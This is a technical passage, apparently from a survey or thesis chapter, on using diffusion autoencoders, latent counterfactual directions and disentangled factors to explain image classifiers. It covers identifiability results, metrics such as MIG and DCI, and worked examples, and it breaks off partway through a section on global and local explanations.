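DiVE shares its groups of coordinates across images, but it still searches for a new change within each group every time. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, looked for a single direction in latent space that would flip a classifier's decision on any image. They used the diffusion autoencoder by Preechakul and colleagues, which represents an image by a short code and a noise map. The search needs one image and only the classifier's outputs:

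1. Encode the image, and keep its noise map fixed.
2. Add many small random changes to the code, and decode each result.
3. Record the classifier's score for each decoded image and how different the image looks from the original.
4. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the code.
5. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predictions. This gives the direction in which the score falls fastest for little visible change.

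The gradient comes from the proxy, so the classifier can remain a black box. To explain another image, Sobieski and Biecek move its code along the same direction and try a range of step sizes. One direction flipped 96 to 97.5 per cent of decisions about age and smiling in two collections of celebrity faces. For five findings on chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 75 per cent for lung lesions to 91 per cent for lung opacity. They used a downloaded autoencoder trained on other photographs for one of the face collections, but had to train one for the other collection and the X-rays.

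The direction is global in that it changes the classifier's decision across images, but the features it alters vary from face to face. The same age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman and mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. They also repeated the search from five source images. The five directions flipped 96.4 per cent of decisions on average, with little variation, but they changed the eyes and chin in different ways. Several different edits can therefore achieve a high flip rate, so the rate alone does not identify the aspect that the classifier uses.

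To find which parts of an edit mattered, Sobieski and Biecek generate a series of images along the direction and compute a map of pixel relevance. At each step, they divide the change in the classifier's score by the change in a pixel. Because all the pixels change together, this attributes the whole change in the score to every pixel. A pixel that changes at a constant rate gets full credit even if it has no effect on the classifier's score. In their example, the map emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose, which is plausible for a smile classifier, but the formula cannot distinguish pixels that affect the score from others that changed at the same time.

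More directions come from the proxy's second derivatives. They are perpendicular to one another and produced visibly different edits. For smiles, the best three flipped 91, 78 and 73 per cent of decisions. However, perpendicular directions in the code can still change overlapping aspects of the image, and here they all changed the mouth and cheeks.

### Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders

In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) fix the directions before considering any classifier. Their method, DiDAE, edits an image in four steps.

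A frozen encoder, whose weights never change, converts the image to a code z. For faces, Bender and Morik use CLIP, a large network trained to match images with captions. They train a diffusion decoder to rebuild images from these codes. Running the decoder backwards gives the image's noise map.

**Splitting the code into components.** A dictionary of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … expresses z as a list of coefficients c₁, c₂, …, one for each direction. If the researcher has labels for attributes such as hair colour, the dictionary comes from orthogonal Procrustes. Z is the table of codes, with one row per image, and S is the corresponding table of labels. The method finds the perpendicular directions Ω that minimise ‖ZΩ − S‖² by computing the singular value decomposition SᵀZ = UΣVᵀ and setting Ω = VUᵀ. Each labelled attribute then has its own direction. But if the codes for two attributes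 overlap, as those for make-up and gender may, perpendicular directions cannot match both exactly.

Without labels, the researcher applies the decomposition to Z itself. This gives the directions along which the codes vary most, and a person must look at the edits to learn what each one controls. Bender and Morik tested this on synthetic images of a small square. Two components matched the brightness of the square and of the background, but two others mixed its horizontal and vertical position. This was an easy test, because they had trained the encoder to output exactly these four properties.

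There are two ways to edit one component. Component reflection changes its coefficient from c_k to −c_k without using the classifier. Boundary inversion calculates how far to move along v_k to reverse a particular classifier's output.

**Decode the result.** The diffusion decoder combines the edited code with the original noise map to produce the new image.

DiDAE is fast because none of these steps requires the classifier's gradient or a search for each image. On one graphics processor, it generated about 12 counterfactual faces per second. DiME and ACE, which use the classifier's gradient to guide or correct a diffusion model, each generated about 0.01 per second, and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, generated 1.25. For the simpler images of squares, the rates were about 64 per second for DiDAE, 2.95 for FastDiME and 0.02 for DiME and ACE.

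Bender and Morik timed only the generation of the images, not the training of the decoder, so DiDAE's speed advantage is largest for someone who needs many explanations. DiDAE is faster than SCE, a gradient-based method, but SCE gave better results for networks trained from scratch. Bender and Morik suspect that DiDAE loses detail when it runs the decoder backwards, and that some reflected codes lie outside the region where the decoder works well.

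### Why a flip alone does not show reliance

Boundary inversion begins by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum wᵀz that imitates the classifier's output. A positive score stands for one class and a negative score for the other. The edit then adds

δ = −2 · (wᵀz / wᵀv_k) · v_k

to the code. The new score is wᵀz − 2wᵀz = −wᵀz, so the probe switches from one class to the other with the same confidence.

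For a code z = (1, 1) and a probe with weights w = (1, 2), the score is 1 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 3. Boundary inversion moves the code by −6 along the first axis or by −3 along the second. Reflection moves it by −2 along either axis.

| Edit | New code | New score | Does the class flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary inversion, first component | (−5, 1) | −3 | Yes |
| Boundary inversion, second component | (1, −2) | −3 | Yes |
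| Reflection, first component | (−1, 1) | 1 | No |
| Reflection, second component | (1, −1) | −1 | Yes |

Boundary inversion flips the class with both components, although the second has twice the weight. A third component with a weight of 0.01 would also flip it, after a step of −600. The method fails only if a component's weight is exactly zero, which rarely happens in a probe fitted to noisy data. Almost any component can therefore flip the class, including one the classifier practically ignores.

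The size of the step is more informative. If each component follows a standard normal distribution, about one value in 22 is at least as far from zero as −2, but fewer than one in a million are as far as −5. The edit of the second component is therefore unusual but plausible, while the edit of the first produces a code that the decoder almost certainly never received during training. The classifier's output for that image reveals little about how it treats real ones.

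Reflection avoids the need to choose an arbitrary step size, and it distinguishes the two components in the example. But it works well only for a coefficient whose typical values lie on both sides of zero. If the coefficient is between 4 and 6 for all real images, reflecting a 5 to −5 also moves it outside the range of the real data.

Boundary inversion is guaranteed to reverse the probe's score, but the classifier may respond differently to the decoded image. For a hair-colour classifier, only 42 per cent of the edits were assigned the target class by both the classifier and a second network, a measure called the non-adversarial flip rate.

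A researcher who reports that changing a component flips the classifier's output should also report how far the component had to move relative to its normal range, and whether the edited image still looks real.

### Reusable factors and single edits

DiDAE provides a set of components that a researcher can apply to any image and any classifier. Many recent methods produce only one edit for each image. That edit can show someone how the classifier's decision about their photograph could change, but it doesn't show whether the edits to two images change the same aspect.

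LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues, produces single edits. It leaves the generator fixed and trains an additional network to move codes between classes. Each training example pairs random noise z₀ with the code z₁ of an image that the classifier assigned to class c. The network receives c and a point on the straight line from z₀ to z₁, and learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. To edit an image, the method follows the predicted velocities backwards from the image's code, which removes what is typical of its class, and then forwards with another class label, which adds what is typical of that class. Smaller steps blend the two classes, so the procedure can stop as soon as the classifier's label changes.

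Training LeapFactual requires only the classifier's predicted labels, so it could even explain a human annotator's decisions. On the ten digits, 98.7 per cent of its images received the target label. But the method changes everything that distinguishes one class from another at once, without separating the changes into factors. The additional network, though much smaller than the generator, must also be retrained for each classifier.

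LeapFactual has an optional further stage that continues past the decision boundary toward more typical examples of the target class. Cao and colleagues tested this with a weak classifier of galaxy shapes that was 81.1 per cent accurate. When they added edited images from the boundary to its training data, labelled with the target class, accuracy fell to 79.7 per cent. With images from the further stage, it rose to 82.4 per cent. The further stage produces better training data, but the boundary images explain the classifier better because the further stage adds features that were not needed to change the classifier's decision.

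*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, a method whose factors have names. It adds a layer to a diffusion model, and each unit in that layer stands for a labelled concept, such as "Smiling" or "Young". A user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant parts of the image. The same switches work for every photograph. However, users can switch only concepts that people labelled beforehand, and the diffusion model has to be trained with those labels.

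They also asked C-VCE to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in its training data. C-VCE mostly left the beards out, and an external classifier detected them in only 1.3 per cent of the results, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier diffusion method, which pasted on unnatural-looking beards. If an auditor used the C-VCE images to test whether another classifier responds to beards on women, that classifier's output would hardly change, even if it depended on beards, because almost none of the images contain one. The auditor therefore has to check that an edit took place before concluding that the classifier ignores it.

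Pixel-level methods do not describe changes in terms of latent factors. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) takes a diffusion model and a classifier that others have trained, adds some noise to a photograph, and uses the classifier's gradient to steer the image toward the target class as the noise is removed. At every step, it allows changes only where the gradient is largest, usually in 5 or 10 per cent of the pixels and a narrow margin around them. This keeps the background intact, and the method runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the process about three times faster again by repeatedly refining the image at one noise level.

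These methods suit local aspects such as a smile better than the slant of a digit or the lighting of a whole scene, which cannot change within a small mask. Each new image also gets its own mask and edit, so someone who wants a global explanation has to look through many pairs of images and decide which edits belong together.

| Method | What it needs from a new classifier | What it produces | Are the factors reusable? |
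|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | Outputs and gradient | Several edits per image | Partly: shared groups of unnamed coordinates |
| Global counterfactual directions | Outputs | One edit per direction | Partly: the same direction can change different aspects |
| DiDAE | Outputs, to fit the probe | One edit per component | Yes, with names if labels exist |
| LeapFactual | Predicted labels, to train a network | A single edit | No |
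| C-VCE | Gradient, to locate the edit | One edit per labelled concept | Yes, with names |
| MaskDiME and FiRe | Outputs and gradient | A single local edit | No |

### When only the output is available

An auditor may be able to query a classifier through a paid interface but have no images of the kind it was trained on. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from class probabilities alone. It uses a fixed text-to-image model as the generator and searches over written descriptions instead of numerical codes. The search starts with a vague prompt, such as "a picture of a random object". In each round, the image model draws what the prompt describes, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under study. One language model then suggests how to change the prompt, based on the probability and whether it is rising, and another rewrites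 it.

When a prompt scores well, UNBOX also generates an image from each word in it and ranks the words by the probability the classifier gives each image. This produces a short list of words for each class. For "dog sled", the list might include huskies, snow and winter clothing as well as the sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the five highest-ranked words were to the true class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a convolutional network and 0.49 for a vision transformer, while random words scored 0.03. CLIPDissect, which requires the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. These results show that UNBOX can often recover what a class is about, but not that each word on the list affects the output independently, because a prompt for "snow" may also produce trees, mountains or a sled.

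UNBOX also found a well-known shortcut in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background correlates with the type of bird. The search started from "a picture of a bird", and a vision-language model described the generated images that the classifier had confidently assigned to each class. The most frequent descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. These words match the bias, but they are weak evidence that the classifier depends on it, because an image model tends to draw ducks on water whether or not the classifier relies on water. A stronger test would keep the bird the same and change only the background, which a latent factor for the background would allow.

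Each step of the search takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the maximum of 1,000 steps takes more than four hours for one class. An auditor who has suitable images and a good autoencoder can learn more from the classifier's outputs alone by using global counterfactual directions or DiDAE, because both keep most of the original photograph unchanged.

### Choosing between the two routes

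A fixed generator can be used to explain many classifiers on similar data without being retrained for each one. Its factors also stay the same across classifiers, so a difference between two explanations reflects a difference between the classifiers. The risk is that no factor controls the aspect a classifier uses, as happened with the retinal generator that Lang and colleagues trained without the classifier. A factor can also combine several aspects, such as hair colour and make-up, that training with the classifier might have separated.

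The auditor can check for missing aspects before deciding. With an ordinary autoencoder, the auditor only needs to encode and decode a set of real images and query the classifier on both versions. If the outputs differ, the generator has lost or distorted something the classifier uses. A diffusion autoencoder can pass this check even when its code lacks an aspect, because the noise map may contain that aspect and restore it in every reconstruction. The auditor should therefore decode each code again with a new noise map and query the classifier on the result. If the output changes, the classifier depends on something outside the code, and searching the codes will not find it.

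## Checking that each factor controls one aspect

A generator that captures every aspect a classifier uses may still combine several of them in one factor. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) describe a standard photograph classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to associate darkness with them. A factor that controls only darkness would reveal this, but one that also changes the shape of the lights would not show which of the two the classifier responded to.

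### What disentanglement requires

Suppose that true aspects s₁, …, s_n produce the images and that an encoder returns the factors z₁, …, z_n. The factors are disentangled if each one is an invertible function of exactly one aspect:

z_i = h_i(s_π(i)),

where π is some reordering. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use this condition to define component-wise identifiability. It leaves the order and scale of the factors open, so the fourth factor may hold slant with its sign reversed or its scale stretched. Stretching changes the spacing of a latent sweep but not the factor's mutual information with the classifier's output.

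*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (Shao, Stelzner and Kersting, 2022) adopts a two-part definition. Consistency means that factor z_i stays the same when every aspect except aspect s_i changes. Restrictiveness means that changing s_i leaves all the other factors the same. A factor that always equals zero is perfectly consistent, so z_i must also carry information about s_i.

These definitions refer to true aspects, which nobody knows for most datasets. Allen instead defines disentanglement through the generator alone. The probability density over the images it can produce must be a product of independent one-dimensional densities, one for each factor. Allen proves that this is equivalent to requiring that small changes in different factors change the image in perpendicular directions, and that how much a factor changes the image does not depend on the other factors. This is stricter than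 everyday usage. For example, a square's size and position fail the second condition because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one by the same distance, but most people would call them separate aspects.

Factors can be statistically independent without each controlling one aspect, because standard normal factors stay independent when rotated. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give the example of a face model with factors for head angle a, skin brightness s and hair length h. After a rotation, one of the new factors is 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, so changing it alters all three aspects at once.

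O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim for yet another property, the separation of causal from noncausal factors. A model can separate them perfectly while mixing aspects within the causal group, the noncausal group or both.

### Penalties that encourage independence

The β-VAE changes the training objective of a variational autoencoder by multiplying the divergence from the prior by a number β greater than 1:

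E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Averaged over the dataset, the divergence is the sum of two terms, I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes across all images. Penalising the second term discourages dependence between the factors. Penalising the first reduces the information the code holds about the image, so a higher β tends to give blurrier pictures. An explanation based on them may miss detail that the classifier uses.

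Two other methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, keep the original objective and subtract a multiple of the total correlation, which measures only the dependence between factors. For two normally distributed factors with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), or 0.14 nats for ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats for ρ = 0.9. It has no simple formula in general, so FactorVAE estimates it by training a network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. The estimate is the average of log(D / (1 − D)) over real codes, where D is the probability the network assigns to a code being real. When the factors are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of codes, so D is one half everywhere and the estimate is zero. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (Wang and Yao, 2024) adds the same penalty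 to a generative adversarial network.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested six such methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of codes drawn at random from the encoder's clouds, but for every method except one, the total correlation of the clouds' means generally rose. Researchers normally use the mean as an image's code, so mutual information computed from the codes of real images may differ from information flow even after training with a strong penalty.

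### Why the data do not determine the factors

Even perfect independence would not settle which factors are the right ones. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution but mix all of the originals. Their proof constructs these sets in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
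2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Convert back to percentiles, and then to the original distributions.

Suppose two uniform factors have the values (0.5, 0.5), and the first rises to 0.9. Step 2 turns (0.9, 0.5) into (1.28, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), and step 4 returns (0.82, 0.82). Changing one original factor has moved both new factors from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the new factors are also uniform and independent. The result therefore does not depend on the symmetry of the normal distribution.

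A generator that first undoes this mixing and then draws the image produces the same images with the same probabilities, so no method that learns only from images can distinguish the two generators. The theorem still allows disentanglement in practice, but it must come from assumptions about the model and the data, which Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state.

### Two explanations of one classifier

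Suppose α₁ is stroke thickness, α₂ is slant, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A classifier flags a digit (Y = 1) whenever α₁ + α₂ is positive. If α₁ = t, the probability of a flag is the probability that α₂ exceeds −t, which is Φ(t). Across digits, Φ(t) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the entropy of the output given thickness averages exactly 0.5 nats. Thickness alone therefore provides 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats of information about the output, and so does slant. Together they determine the output, so their joint score is 0.693 nats.

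Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

γ₁ = (α₁ + α₂)/√2, γ₂ = (α₁ − α₂)/√2.

The classifier flags a digit exactly when γ₁ is positive, whatever the value of γ₂.

| | Original factors | Rotated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first factor | 0.193 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Score of the second factor | 0.193 nats | 0 |
| Joint score, I(α; Y) | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Distribution of generated images | Same as the data | Same as the data |

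The training objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues adds the joint score to a measure of data fidelity. Both terms are the same for the two sets of factors, so the objective can't favour either set. Yet in one explanation the classifier depends equally on two aspects, and in the other it depends on only one. Sweeping γ₁ makes the writing thicker and more slanted at the same time, so a viewer who noticed only the thickness would wrongly conclude that slant doesn't affect the classifier's output.

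The rotated factors may be the right ones. If writers who press harder also slant their letters more, γ₁ could be pen pressure, and the original factors would then split a single dependence into two. The images and the classifier's outputs are the same whichever set of factors is right.

In an appendix, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues consider replacing the joint score with the average of the individual scores, which might make the factors easier to visualise. This average is 0.193 nats for the original factors and 0.347 for the rotated ones, so it would always select the rotated set. Training with one causal and one noncausal factor also selects γ₁, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier. The classifier can't be used to choose among rotations of the noncausal factors, because every rotation has a score near zero.

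### Why autoencoders favour some axes

An ordinary variational autoencoder favours some rotations over others because the encoder's clouds cannot stretch diagonally. Rolínek and colleagues explain that the random noise in each factor blurs the reconstruction by an amount that depends on how the axes are oriented.

Suppose raising thickness by 1 moves the image a distance of 3 in pixel space, raising slant by 1 moves it a distance of 1, and the two movements are perpendicular. If the encoder's noise has variances v₁ and v₂, the expected squared error from the noise is 9v₁ + v₂. The divergence penalty limits how small the product v₁v₂ can be. For a product of 0.0001, the smallest possible error is 0.06, at v₁ = 0.0033 and v₂ = 0.03. If the factors are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each mixes thickness and slant, raising either one by 1 moves the image a squared distance of 5. The error becomes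 5v₁ + 5v₂, which is at least 0.10 for the same product. Training therefore favours thickness and slant over their mixtures.

If both aspects moved the image by the same distance, every rotation would give the same error, so none would be preferred. The preferred axes resemble those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same effect in a linear model, where rotating the solution left the likelihood unchanged but worsened the approximation that the autoencoder optimises.

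This tendency can resolve the ambiguity between the two explanations, but it does so based on the size of pixel changes, not on the classifier or what an aspect means.

### Scoring factors when the aspects have labels

On synthetic datasets, where researchers know the true aspects of every image, they can measure disentanglement directly. The mutual information gap finds, for each aspect, the factor that carries the most information about it and the runner-up:

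MIG = average over aspects k of [ I(z_first; s_k) − I(z_second; s_k) ] / H(s_k).

A score of 1 means each aspect has one factor that determines it, and no other factor carries information about that aspect. If the two factors are thickness and slant rotated by 45 degrees, both carry equal information about each aspect, so the gap is zero.

The disentanglement-completeness-informativeness scores (DCI) start with a model that predicts each aspect from all the factors, and record how much each factor contributes to the prediction. Suppose that three factors have these importances:

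| | Thickness | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement compares the numbers in each row. z₁ and z₃ each serve one aspect, so both score 1. The importance of z₂ divides into 17 per cent for thickness and 83 per cent for slant. With logarithms to base 2, because there are two aspects, this division has an entropy of 0.65, and z₂ scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Weighting each factor by its share of the total importance gives

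0.45 · 1 + 0.30 · 0.35 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.81.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, with logarithms to base 3 because there are three factors. Thickness scores 0.70 and slant only 0.37, because slant is spread over two factors. The average is 0.54. Informativeness is the prediction error.

Low disentanglement harms an explanation of a classifier more than low completeness does. A viewer of the sweeps can recognise the repetition when two factors both control slant, but may attribute the classifier's response to the wrong aspect when one factor controls two. The mutual information gap does not distinguish between these problems and would be close to zero for slant in the table.

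The choice of score can change which method looks best. In Wang and Yao's comparison of nine methods on images of simple shapes, IB-GAN had the second-highest result on a score of how well the factors predict the aspects, but the lowest on one based on mutual information. Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI disentanglement agree closely, and that most other scores also correlate, though how strongly depends on the dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the extended version of their study, adds that the scores differ systematically and do not always agree on which models count as disentangled.

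The random seed affects a model's score about as much as the method does. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error or total correlation, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, but in only 59.3 per cent on a different dataset.

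### Assumptions that determine the factors

Identifiability requires information beyond the images, or restrictions on how the aspects produce them.

One source of information is an additional variable observed with every image, used by methods such as iVAE (the identifiable variational autoencoder). The factors must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must vary enough with it. Suppose that thickness and slant both have variance 1 among adults, but that thickness has variance 4 among children. After a 45-degree rotation, the factors are still uncorrelated for adults but have a correlation of 0.6 for children. Only the original axes are independent in both groups. Using the classifier's own output Y as the additional variable would be convenient but could mislead. In the example of the two explanations, γ₁ and γ₂ are independent given Y, while α₁ and α₂ are not, so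 the method would favour the rotated factors even if thickness and slant were the true aspects.

Weak supervision uses pairs of images that share one aspect while the others vary. Shao and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two images' values for the factor that should control the shared aspect. A factor that is always zero would satisfy this penalty, so they also use a few labels to make the factor predict its aspect and to keep the other factors from predicting it. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) use pairs to train an invertible translation from an existing network's hidden representation to separate factors, with one residual factor for everything the pairs don't cover. If suitable pairs are scarce, a user can draw two sketches that show the change, such as a shape becoming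 rounder, and the method synthesises training images from them.

Esser and colleagues let each factor have many coordinates. For one autoencoder of coloured digits, they estimated that the digit needed 12 of the 64 coordinates and the colour needed 19. A method that allows one number per aspect would have to leave out part of such an aspect or spread it over several factors. To train with pairs of images that share an aspect, the user has to know the aspect beforehand, and the pairs must not share anything else. If every pair of 3s is also a pair of red digits, the factor for shape may include colour.

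Leemann and colleagues study what a researcher can recover without labels or pairs from an already trained encoder. Their results assume that the encoder stores each aspect along a straight line.

| Method | What the aspects must satisfy | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder stores them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Nothing further |
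| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | No condition | Each aspect changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | No condition | The aspects change the image in perpendicular directions, and their relative effects vary between images |

The last two methods also require an encoder that ignores every image change not caused by the aspects. ICA allows only one normal component, so it cannot separate the factors of an autoencoder whose codes match the usual normal prior. Disjoint mechanisms suit a picture in which one aspect controls a bird's wing and another its head, but not handwriting, where thickness and slant affect the same pixels.

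The methods behaved as predicted on two synthetic datasets built to satisfy one condition and violate the other. With more realistic training, the gains were moderate. On images of three-dimensional shapes with correlated floor and background colours, DMA raised the DCI score of a β-VAE from 0.50 to 0.64, while PCA lowered it to 0.26. For FactorVAE and a different pair of correlated aspects, DMA lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56. In the hidden layer of a classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the training data had no correlations, but ICA scored 0.31 and DMA 0.39 when the data had a moderate correlation. A researcher therefore needs some idea of whether the aspects are correlated before choosing a method.

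Two more recent results restrict the generator instead. In the 2026 version of the paper, Allen proves that if a generator meets the two conditions on its effects, its independent factors are unique up to order and sign. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because rotating the factors generally breaks the requirement of perpendicular effects. But real generators satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the guarantee doesn't cover an aspect that violates them.

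Kong and colleagues assume that concepts form a hierarchy with few connections, in which a high-level concept such as "bicycle" depends on a coherent arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. Among all models that fit the data, they prefer the one with the fewest connections. They prove that each learned concept then matches a single true one, provided that the image retains all the information about the concepts and the true hierarchy is sparse enough. They also applied the approach to text-to-image diffusion models and produced concept graphs that can be used to steer the generated pictures. This is evidence of useful control, but it does not confirm that the sparsity assumption holds for real photographs, because nobody knows the true concepts behind them.

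### What correlated training data do to the factors

Most of the penalties assume that the true aspects are independent. Suppose instead that thickness and slant have a correlation of 0.8 and change the image equally strongly in perpendicular directions. An autoencoder trained on such data tends to learn one factor that raises both aspects together and another that raises one while lowering the other. These factors are independent, as the prior requires.

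Now suppose a classifier uses only thickness and flags every digit that is thicker than average. The shared factor carries 0.47 nats of information about the output, and the other factor carries 0.03. Changing the shared factor alters slant almost as visibly as thickness, so a researcher could easily report that the classifier depends on slant when it doesn't. Training with the influence term would align the causal factor with thickness, but sweeping that factor would still change slant.

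Shao and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every digit in the training set had its own colour. When they gave ordinary autoencoders new combinations of digit and colour, some reconstructions reverted to the shape or colour of the training pairing. In a sweep of the colour factor, such a generator might turn a red 3 into a green 8, and a classifier that ignores colour would then appear to respond to it. Adding 600 weakly supervised images to the 60,000 training images let their own model generate combinations that were absent from its training data.

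Moderate correlation is less damaging. In an experiment by Leemann and colleagues, a β-VAE handled correlations up to about 0.5 but performed worse above that. Beyond about 0.85, even DMA and IMA did not help, possibly because the autoencoder had merged the two aspects.

Researchers disagree about whether learned factors should be independent. Wang and Yao propose a compromise in which basic properties such as colour and shape are independent, while concepts built from them, such as "apple", need not be. But basic properties can be correlated too. Height and weight, an example from Leemann and colleagues, are both directly measurable and clearly related.

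This conflicts with the goal of keeping explanations within the data. If all 3s in the data are red, showing that a classifier ignores colour requires generating a 3 in another colour. Researchers who use weak supervision to separate the factors should therefore report which generated combinations are absent from the data.

### Checks when the true aspects are unknown

An auditor of a new classifier usually has no table of true aspects, so they can't compute MIG or DCI. The most direct substitute is to retrain the generator with different random seeds. Ten runs are practical for the small digit models, which take about half an hour per run, but usually not for StylEx, which takes a week per run.

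The factors of different runs have no common order or sign, so the auditor has to match them:

1. Encode the same set of images with both models.
2. Compute the correlation between every factor of one run and every factor of the other, ignoring signs. A rank correlation also tolerates stretched scales.
3. Pair the factors one to one so that the total correlation of the pairs is as high as possible.
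4. Compare the paired factors' sweeps and their individual information flow.

If both runs found the same factors, each factor in one run has a correlation near 1 with one factor in the other and little correlation with the rest. If one run rotated two factors by 45 degrees, the four correlations between them are all about 0.71, so neither factor has a clear match. The auditor can then test whether the two factors of one run together predict each factor of the other. If they do, both runs found the same two-dimensional space but chose different axes for it. In that case, the joint score is still meaningful, but a ranking of the individual factors is not.

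Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Every run has the same training data and the same bias toward directions with large pixel effects, so all ten may learn the same mixture of thickness and slant.

Inspecting sweeps can reveal a factor that mixes several aspects. Wang and Yao swept the rotation factor of a digit model trained without their independence penalty and found that the digit's width and identity also changed. An auditor should repeat each sweep from many different images, because a factor that changes only slant in thin digits may also close a loop in thick ones. Encoding the swept images again and checking that only one factor moved can't replace this inspection. A model whose latent axes are rotated, so that its factors mix aspects, passes that test perfectly because its encoder and generator use the same rotated axes.

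Sweeps depend on what a viewer notices, so it helps to label a few hundred images for the aspects most likely to matter, such as darkness in the jack-o'-lantern example. The auditor can then compute the table of importances for those aspects and look for factors that are important for more than one. The table will not show whether a factor also controls an aspect that nobody labeled.

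## Reading global and local explanations from the factors

Once a researcher knows what each factor controls and which factors mix several aspects, they still have to query the classifier and interpret the results. Global and local explanations come from the same sweeps, but the factors that matter can differ between them.

### The global procedure

1. Compute each factor's information flow to the output, first alone and then with the other factors known, and rank the factors. The second score also detects factors that act only in combination.
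2. Take a few hundred inputs, sweep each factor for every input, and record the classifier's output at each step.
3. Plot one curve per input as well as the average curve.
4. Look at the images from each sweep and write down everything that changes.
5. Do the same for the low-ranking factors, because their sweeps show what the classifier ignores.

The ranking can also use a measure that is easier to explain than information flow. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to medical classifiers and ranked attributes by how often they mattered. The researchers moved each coordinate up and down by a fixed number of standard deviations and counted the images for which the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. A doctor can understand "this attribute matters in 40 per cent of images" without knowing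 any information theory. But the count ignores changes below the threshold, so an attribute that shifts the probability by 0.10 in every image scores zero and ranks below one that shifts it by 0.20 in a tenth of the images.

Lang and colleagues also discarded attributes that moved the prediction in opposite directions, to exclude edits that had pushed the image outside the data distribution. This rule, like the similar one in AttFind, can also remove real dependences.

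### The local procedure

1. Encode the input, decode it again, and check that the classifier's output barely changes. Otherwise the sweeps will explain the reconstruction and not the original.
2. Read the factor values and compare them with the prior. A value of 2, for example, is higher than about 98 per cent of values.
3. Vary one factor at a time over its normal range, keep the others at their encoded values, and record the output. Note the smallest change that flips the decision.
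4. If no single factor flips it, vary several together.

The spread of the encoder's cloud can make a local explanation uncertain. Suppose the output changes when a factor crosses zero, and the encoder gives that factor a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 37 per cent of the cloud then lies below zero, so the sweep should start from several codes drawn from the cloud.

### Where the two explanations differ

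Let α₁ be stroke thickness and α₂ slant, both independent and standard normal. A classifier flags a digit (Y = 1) only when both are positive, so it flags a quarter of all digits and the entropy of its output is 0.562 nats. Among digits with above-average thickness it flags half, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.693 nats, and among the others it flags none, which leaves no uncertainty. The average is 0.347 nats, so

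I(α₁; Y) = 0.562 − 0.347 = 0.216 nats (before rounding).

By symmetry, slant has the same score. The two scores add up to 0.431 nats, and the other 0.131 nats require knowing both factors. If slant is already known, thickness adds 0.347 nats instead of 0.216.

Globally, the classifier depends equally on thickness and slant. As thickness passes zero in a sweep, the average output rises from 0 to 0.5. The output jumps from 0 to 1 for the half of the digits with positive slant and stays at 0 for the rest. Someone who saw only the average curve might wrongly conclude that thickness moderately raises the chance of a flag for every digit.

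The local explanation depends on where the digit lies. The table shows what happens when the sign of one or both factors is reversed.

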